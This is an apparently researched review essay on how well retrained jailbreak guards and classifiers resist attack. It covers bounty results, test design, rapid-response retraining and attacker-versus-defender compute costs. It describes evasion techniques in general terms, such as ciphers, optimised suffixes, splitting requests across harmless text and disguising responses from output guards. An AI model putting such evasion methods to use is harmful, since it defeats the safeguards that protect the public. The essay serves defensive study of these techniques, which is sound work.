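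Even when a chatbot complies, a complicated disguise may distract it and make its answer worse. Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured this loss in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They compared models' accuracy on questions from five science benchmarks, mostly in biology, when asked plainly and when put through 28 jailbreaks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, lost 7.7% when it could think for as long as possible.

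Much of the difference came from ciphers, which made up 19 of the 28 jailbreaks. Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not. So disguises that once ruined the answer may become usable as chatbots improve, even if the guard stays the same. Davies and colleagues' attack, the most successful at evading Anthropic's classifiers, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%.

Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this performance loss when they argue that a model is safe to release. But their main tests used multiple-choice questions, which demand less than a long project. In a preliminary test on one agentic task, a selection of jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%, even for a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. Defenders can still reasonably expect some loss on long tasks, but there is little evidence for it.

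### A fair test of a retrained guard

A fair test needs an attacker that the guard has not trained against, preferably one run by people who did not build the guard. *SelfGrader* (2026) tested its own guard with an adaptive attack, a random search that optimised suffixes against the guard's output, and reports that no prompt got past. That result could mean that the guard is strong or that the search was weak. Kanwat's two searches succeeded on 8% and 94% of requests against the same guard, so a developer who had run only the first would have overestimated the guard's robustness. Testers can reduce this risk by checking that the attack works on the guard before it is retrained, as both of Kanwat's searches did on all 50 requests.

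The testers should also say whether the attacker had the guard's weights, its scores or only its verdicts, and how many queries it could make. A single success rate at the end of the budget doesn't show how hard each success was. Meta SecAlign's training only lowered the success rate from 100% to 96%, but it raised the number of queries from 14 to 37, which made each success somewhat harder. Running the same attack on the original guard, the retrained guard and the unguarded system would separate the effect of retraining from everything else.

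Both versions of the guard should flag the same share of harmless text, as in Liu's comparison of detectors, so that a developer can't lower the attack success rate just by making the guard stricter. Some of the harmless text should be in unusual forms.

An attack should count as successful only if the rewritten request keeps its harmful purpose and the model behind the guard complies. People need to check at least some of the successes, because automated attackers learn to exploit the scoring method. In the StruQ experiment, the attacking model earned a high score by repeating a string many times, which did not reveal a real weakness in the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

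Finally, some of the attackers should be human. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling them how the defence works, which their own contest did not do. They also suggest that researchers try to break their own defences by hand, because designers often know the weak points best.

The table compares published tests of the main guards with these conditions. The range for GuardReasoner and WildGuard covers Wang and colleagues' three programs. The Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard figures are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard figures are for HarmBench.

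| Guard | Who ran the attack | Attacker's feedback and budget | Same false positive rate before and after retraining | Where testers checked for harm | Human attackers | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Outsiders | System's replies; up to 200 queries for LLM-Fuzzer | Not tested | Chatbot's answer | No | 0% to 96% |
| GuardReasoner | Outsiders | System's replies; up to 200 queries for LLM-Fuzzer | Not tested | Chatbot's answer | No | 1% to 92% |
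| Prompt Guard 2 | Outsiders | Scores; 800 queries | Not tested | Agent's actions | Yes | 94% |
| PIGuard | Outsiders | Scores; 800 queries | Not tested | Agent's actions | Unclear | 71% |
| Qwen3Guard | Outsiders | Guard's replies; 60 queries | Not tested | Prompt | No | 99.7% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Outsiders | Guard's replies; 60 queries | Not tested | Prompt | No | 99.2% |
| Shieldstral, retrained | The researcher who retrained it | Scores; 300 queries | Nearly | Prompt | No | 94% |
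| Redwood's injury filter | Its developers' contractors | Scores and suggested edits; no query limit | Nearly | Text shown to the filter | Yes | One failure per 26 minutes |
| DARWIN-Guard | Its developers | None; fixed prompts from held-out families | No | Prompt | No | 26% |

PIGuard's entry for human attackers is unclear. Nasr and colleagues list PIGuard among the defences that people attacked, but it isn't one of the five defences in their detailed contest results.

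No guard in the table has been tested under all the conditions. Prompt Guard 2 comes closest, with outside attackers, a stated budget, human testers and a check on what the agent did. But nobody ran the same attack on the first Prompt Guard at a matched false positive rate, so the result shows that the new version can be beaten but doesn't show how much Meta's retraining helped. Only Kanwat's test and Redwood's compare a guard before and after retraining at nearly the same false positive rate under adaptive attacks. In both, the people who built the defence also ran the attack.

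DARWIN-Guard's 26% is the lowest figure, but it is the only one measured on fixed prompts. No one has published results on how DARWIN-Guard performs against an adaptive attacker that was not used in its training.

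## Does retraining make attacks costly enough to matter?

Retraining probably makes attacks hard enough to matter in a few closed systems that guard a narrow subject. Skilled people needed an average of about 27 hours to find each general way past one version of Anthropic's guards against weapons-related requests, while adaptive programs beat most open guards within a few dozen queries. But the best-defended systems combine retrained guards with other safeguards, so retraining explains only part of their resistance. There is little evidence that retraining produces a comparable gain in open guards that cover every kind of harm.

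### When a beatable guard is still useful

Nasr and colleagues asked whether a determined attacker could break a defence at all. A company also needs to know how much time and money that would take, because a guard can prevent harm by making attacks slower or more expensive than most attackers will accept.

How much this helps depends on the harm. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rapid Response* that one successful attack is too many if a single answer can cause serious damage. If an attacker needs a long series of answers, the company has time to notice the attack and block it.

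*Constitutional Classifiers* applies similar reasoning to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A novice would need detailed, correct answers to many questions and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. Anthropic's researchers therefore focus on universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that reliably get detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a domain.

Purely to illustrate the idea, they consider a project of many steps, in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If ten steps are independent, the chance of getting a detailed answer at all of them is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The steps probably aren't independent, since a trick that works on one question often works on similar ones.

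### Training guards from written rules

Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, permitted content includes explaining school chemistry, and forbidden content includes acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without the usual refusals writes prompts in all the categories, along with harmful and harmless responses. To cover a new danger, the company can change the list and generate new data.

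Programs then translate and paraphrase the texts and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model uses descriptions of known techniques to generate further attacks, some of which run over several messages. Anthropic also adds harmless texts from outside contractors to limit false alarms. This process is mostly adversarial augmentation, although the team also adjusted its guards when it noticed weaknesses during development.

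The resulting system has an input guard and an output guard. The input guard checks the prompt and also blocks attempts to set up a code that would make the response unreadable to the output guard. The output guard reads the response as the chatbot writes it and estimates after every token how likely the complete response is to be harmful. If that likelihood passes a threshold, the system stops the response.

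### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The 183 active participants knew how the system was built and had to get it to answer ten forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. Nine reports reached that level on more than six questions. None matched the unguarded model's full detail on more than five. Many of the best scores came from exploiting the grading method, either with very long answers or by rewording the questions to be nearly harmless.

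The prototype was impractical, however, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version, covering only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. It cut the success rate from 86% to below 5% on automated attacks that used methods left out of training. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

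Anthropic then invited the public to attack a guarded chatbot for a week in February 2025. According to the company's page on *Constitutional Classifiers*, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got the chatbot to answer all eight in the first five days. Four entrants succeeded in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. It paid out $55,000.

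The total hours overstate how long the system took to break, because hundreds of people worked in parallel and the universal jailbreak appeared within a week. On the other hand, participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the guards unchanged throughout, although on a live service it could have updated them as attacks appeared.

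### What changed in 2026

Further testing showed that attackers could scatter a harmful request through a longer harmless text, or have the chatbot disguise its response so that the output guard couldn't interpret it without the prompt. The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), therefore replaces the separate guards with one "exchange classifier" that reads the response together with the prompt.

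This guard took 50% more computation to run than the earlier pair. To reduce this, Anthropic added a first check that needs little computation and sends only suspicious conversations to the larger guard. In the final system, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the chatbot's internal signals. The chatbot has already computed those signals, so the probe adds almost no extra computation.

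The probe has to judge a conversation before it ends, but its training labels describe whole conversations. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless question and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for the shared opening towards 50%. Anthropic avoids this by weighting the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

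Here z̄_t is the probe's raw score at token t, averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and σ turns it into a probability. BCE is the cross-entropy loss for a yes-or-no label y, and τ controls how unequal the weights are. Tokens with high scores get most of the weight, so the probe can score the harmless opening low without penalty, as long as it scores the harmful part high. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation also gets a high weight, so training strongly discourages it.

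The researchers ran a new series of bounties with eight questions. They counted a weakness as high-risk if one attack answered more than five of them with at least half of an unguarded model's detail:

| System | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Live traffic refused | Compute, relative to earlier pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of guards | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
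| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Participants found four universal jailbreaks against the earlier pair, which they reported took an average of 27 hours. They found one against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. They found none against the two-stage version, but outside experts using automated tools succeeded. No one found a universal jailbreak against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks.

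The final system's advantage in robustness is less certain than the table suggests. At the earlier pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would expose between three and four high-risk weaknesses on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The test also used fewer than a third as many attempts as Davies and colleagues' successful attack on Anthropic's classifiers.

The reduction in computing is clearer. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to computing, down from 23.7%. It also reports an 87% fall in refusals, but this compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published in 2025. Compared with the earlier pair when retested in 2026, the final system refused about a third less often, but it refused slightly more often than the two middle versions.

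### Why open, general-purpose guards may gain less

Anthropic's guards have advantages that WildGuard and Qwen3Guard lack. Their weights are private, so attackers must practise on a service where they can be monitored. The final system also uses the chatbot's internal signals, which a guard sold or released separately usually can't access.

The narrow subject also helps, because few ordinary users ask about producing nerve agents and a strict guard therefore blocks few harmless requests. A general guard must also handle insults, fiction, medical questions and security research, where harmful and harmless requests are much harder to separate. When attacks are rare, even a small increase in the false alarm rate can add more false alarms than the number of additional attacks caught.

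*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of a red team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows how much protection can vary within one system. The team needed about five hours to jailbreak a model on a narrow set of biological questions and about ten minutes on other kinds of harm. The speaker attributes the difference to companies' investment in defenses against selected dangers.

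Developers of open guard models can still use the training method. A developer with a limited budget could write detailed rules for one danger and generate many examples of what those rules allow and forbid. But Anthropic's results don't show that the method would make one open guard equally hard to beat on every subject.

### Retraining after one example

A company doesn't have to stop every new attack in advance if it can block each one soon after it appears. Peng and colleagues tested how many examples of an attack a guard needs to block it. They used six published kinds of jailbreak and assumed the company had noticed as few as one successful example of each.

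For each kind of attack, a 70-billion-parameter language model summarised the example's strategy and wrote about 1,000 variants aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on the variants and on harmless prompts from real users. They set its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged, so the guard couldn't improve just by blocking more.

They then measured the share of new attacks that got a harmful answer from the chatbot behind the guard, averaged over three chatbots. After the guard had trained on one example of each kind of attack, that share fell by 99.6% (a factor of more than 240) for new attacks of the same kinds. For altered versions that the guard had not trained on, it fell by 93.6% (a factor of more than 15).

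Much of the improvement came from training on variants of the observed examples. When the researchers trained the guard on repeated copies of those examples instead, both kinds of attack succeeded about 12% of the time. With 1,000 variants of each kind, the rate was about 1.3%. Having a more capable model write the variants also helped, though not consistently.

Refusals of harmless prompts barely rose, but those test prompts came from WildChat, the same collection as the harmless training prompts. The guard might have raised more false alarms on another service.

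A bigger limitation is that the researchers chose the altered attacks in advance and didn't search for new weaknesses in the retrained guard. Such a search later beat Kanwat's retrained guard, even though that guard had done well on held-out attacks.

Peng and colleagues also assumed that a company could identify successful jailbreaks by reviewing responses afterwards. On a live service, this review can be the slowest part. Sangfor's updates from live traffic suggest that quick retraining can work outside a benchmark, though the company didn't test how long attackers took to get around each update.

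Outside researchers could help companies fix jailbreaks sooner by reporting the ones they find. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to do so. Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, so a poor reporting system leaves some attacks working longer than necessary.

### How far computing power goes on each side

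Retraining and attacking both take computing power, so researchers can compare how much each requires. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The tasks included detecting spam and judging whether chatbot responses were harmless.

Most of the attacks used GCG to add a string of tokens to the text. An attack succeeded if the classifier labelled the text correctly without the string and incorrectly with it. In each round of in-loop training, the researchers attacked the current classifier to make 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained on a mix of 1,000 attacked and ordinary texts.

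On several tasks, five rounds of retraining cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. More rounds brought it below 5% for classifiers of every size. Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds but more computing in total, because each round used more.

Attackers could recover some of their success by searching for longer. To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computing power, A, an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent D on adversarial training. On their charts, the relation is roughly

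$$A \propto D^{s},\qquad s<1$$

If s were 0.5, for example, the defender would have to spend four times as much to double the attacker's cost. For every classifier size tested, the attacker gained when both sides doubled their spending, but this advantage shrank as classifiers grew. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough classifier would cost more than defending it, but none of the classifiers tested reached that point.

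This comparison leaves out an advantage for the defender, who trains the guard once and can then use it on every message. In one spam experiment, an attack on a single text used a millionth of the compute that had gone into the model's original training and succeeded about half the time. Adversarial training with only ten times the compute of that one attack cut the success rate to below 10%. For a defender who faces thousands of separate attacks, the training may therefore take little compute per attack, even when s is below 1.

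After training against strings at the end of a text, the larger classifiers kept most of their robustness when the attacker put the string slightly earlier, but no classifier of any size resisted strings placed at the beginning. These experiments provide little evidence about resistance to role-play or persuasion, where the attacker rewrites the request itself.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much computing attacks on language models require. It similarly finds that larger models weren't consistently harder to attack, and that the benefit of size depended on the type of attack. A developer therefore can't assume that switching to a larger guard will make every attack require more computing.

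### Hours and dollars to break current systems

The time an expert needs to get around a system's safeguards is a more practical measure of how hard it is to attack. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get around the older system's safeguards on biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. The newer system took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. That is about 40 times as long, compared with the doubling that Redwood Research achieved with its injury filter.

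The comparison covers two systems, so it doesn't establish a steady trend. It also doesn't isolate the effect of retraining a guard, because companies had added safety training for the chatbot, monitoring during conversations and faster fixes for known jailbreaks. Any of these could have contributed.

AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. More capable systems weren't reliably harder to break, and AISI concludes that the effort companies put into safeguards matters more than capability. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems.

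Well-defended systems could still be beaten in 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that an AISI team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time. On another system, the team used a program to send thousands of prompts, so expert hours may not reflect how much of the work can be automated.

A price in dollars combines some of these costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four leading models on requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that cost less than an estimated $14,000. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each.

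Such a gap could matter a great deal to someone with little money or skill, but it matters less to a well-funded group or to anyone who can get the same help from the model that is cheaper to attack. These prices, like AISI's times, are for complete systems, so they don't show how much of the cost came from the guard.

### One jailbreak, many users

The cost of finding a jailbreak falls quickly if people share it. Suppose it costs C to find, and n people use it before the company blocks it. If each use costs a further c, the average cost per person is

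$$\frac{C}{n}+c$$

If 1,000 users split the cost of a jailbreak that took $14,000 to find, each would pay $14, plus the cost of using it. Adversarial training before release can make jailbreaks more expensive to find, and quick retraining blocks a jailbreak before many people have used it. A company needs both, because the cost per user of even an expensive jailbreak can become small if it works for months.

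A jailbreak is less useful to share if it works on only one question or needs an expert to adjust it each time, which is another reason Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks. In its public test, the borderline universal jailbreak needed substantial changes for some questions, so a novice might have struggled to reuse it.

Open weights make C much smaller, because attackers can practise privately. NVIDIA measured 19 milliseconds per check for an 8-billion-parameter guard that gives only labels. At that speed, the 300 calls that Kanwat's search allowed per request would take about six seconds of hardware time, not counting the time needed to write the attacks.

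Hiding a system's weights doesn't fully prevent attackers from practicing their attacks in private. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that also worked on leading closed systems. An attacker could do most of the searching offline and send only the most promising attempts to the real service.

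A company that puts an open guard in front of its own chatbot can retrain the copy it runs. But if the chatbot is also open, anyone can download it and switch off the guard. AISI notes that developers also can't patch copies that other people already have, so making the guard harder to beat offers little protection for open chatbots.

Even temporary protection can be useful. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems can delay when dangerous abilities become cheap and easy to obtain. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare. The delay may be short, because the cost of building a model with a given level of ability has historically fallen quickly, and the next developer to reach that level may not guard its model as well.
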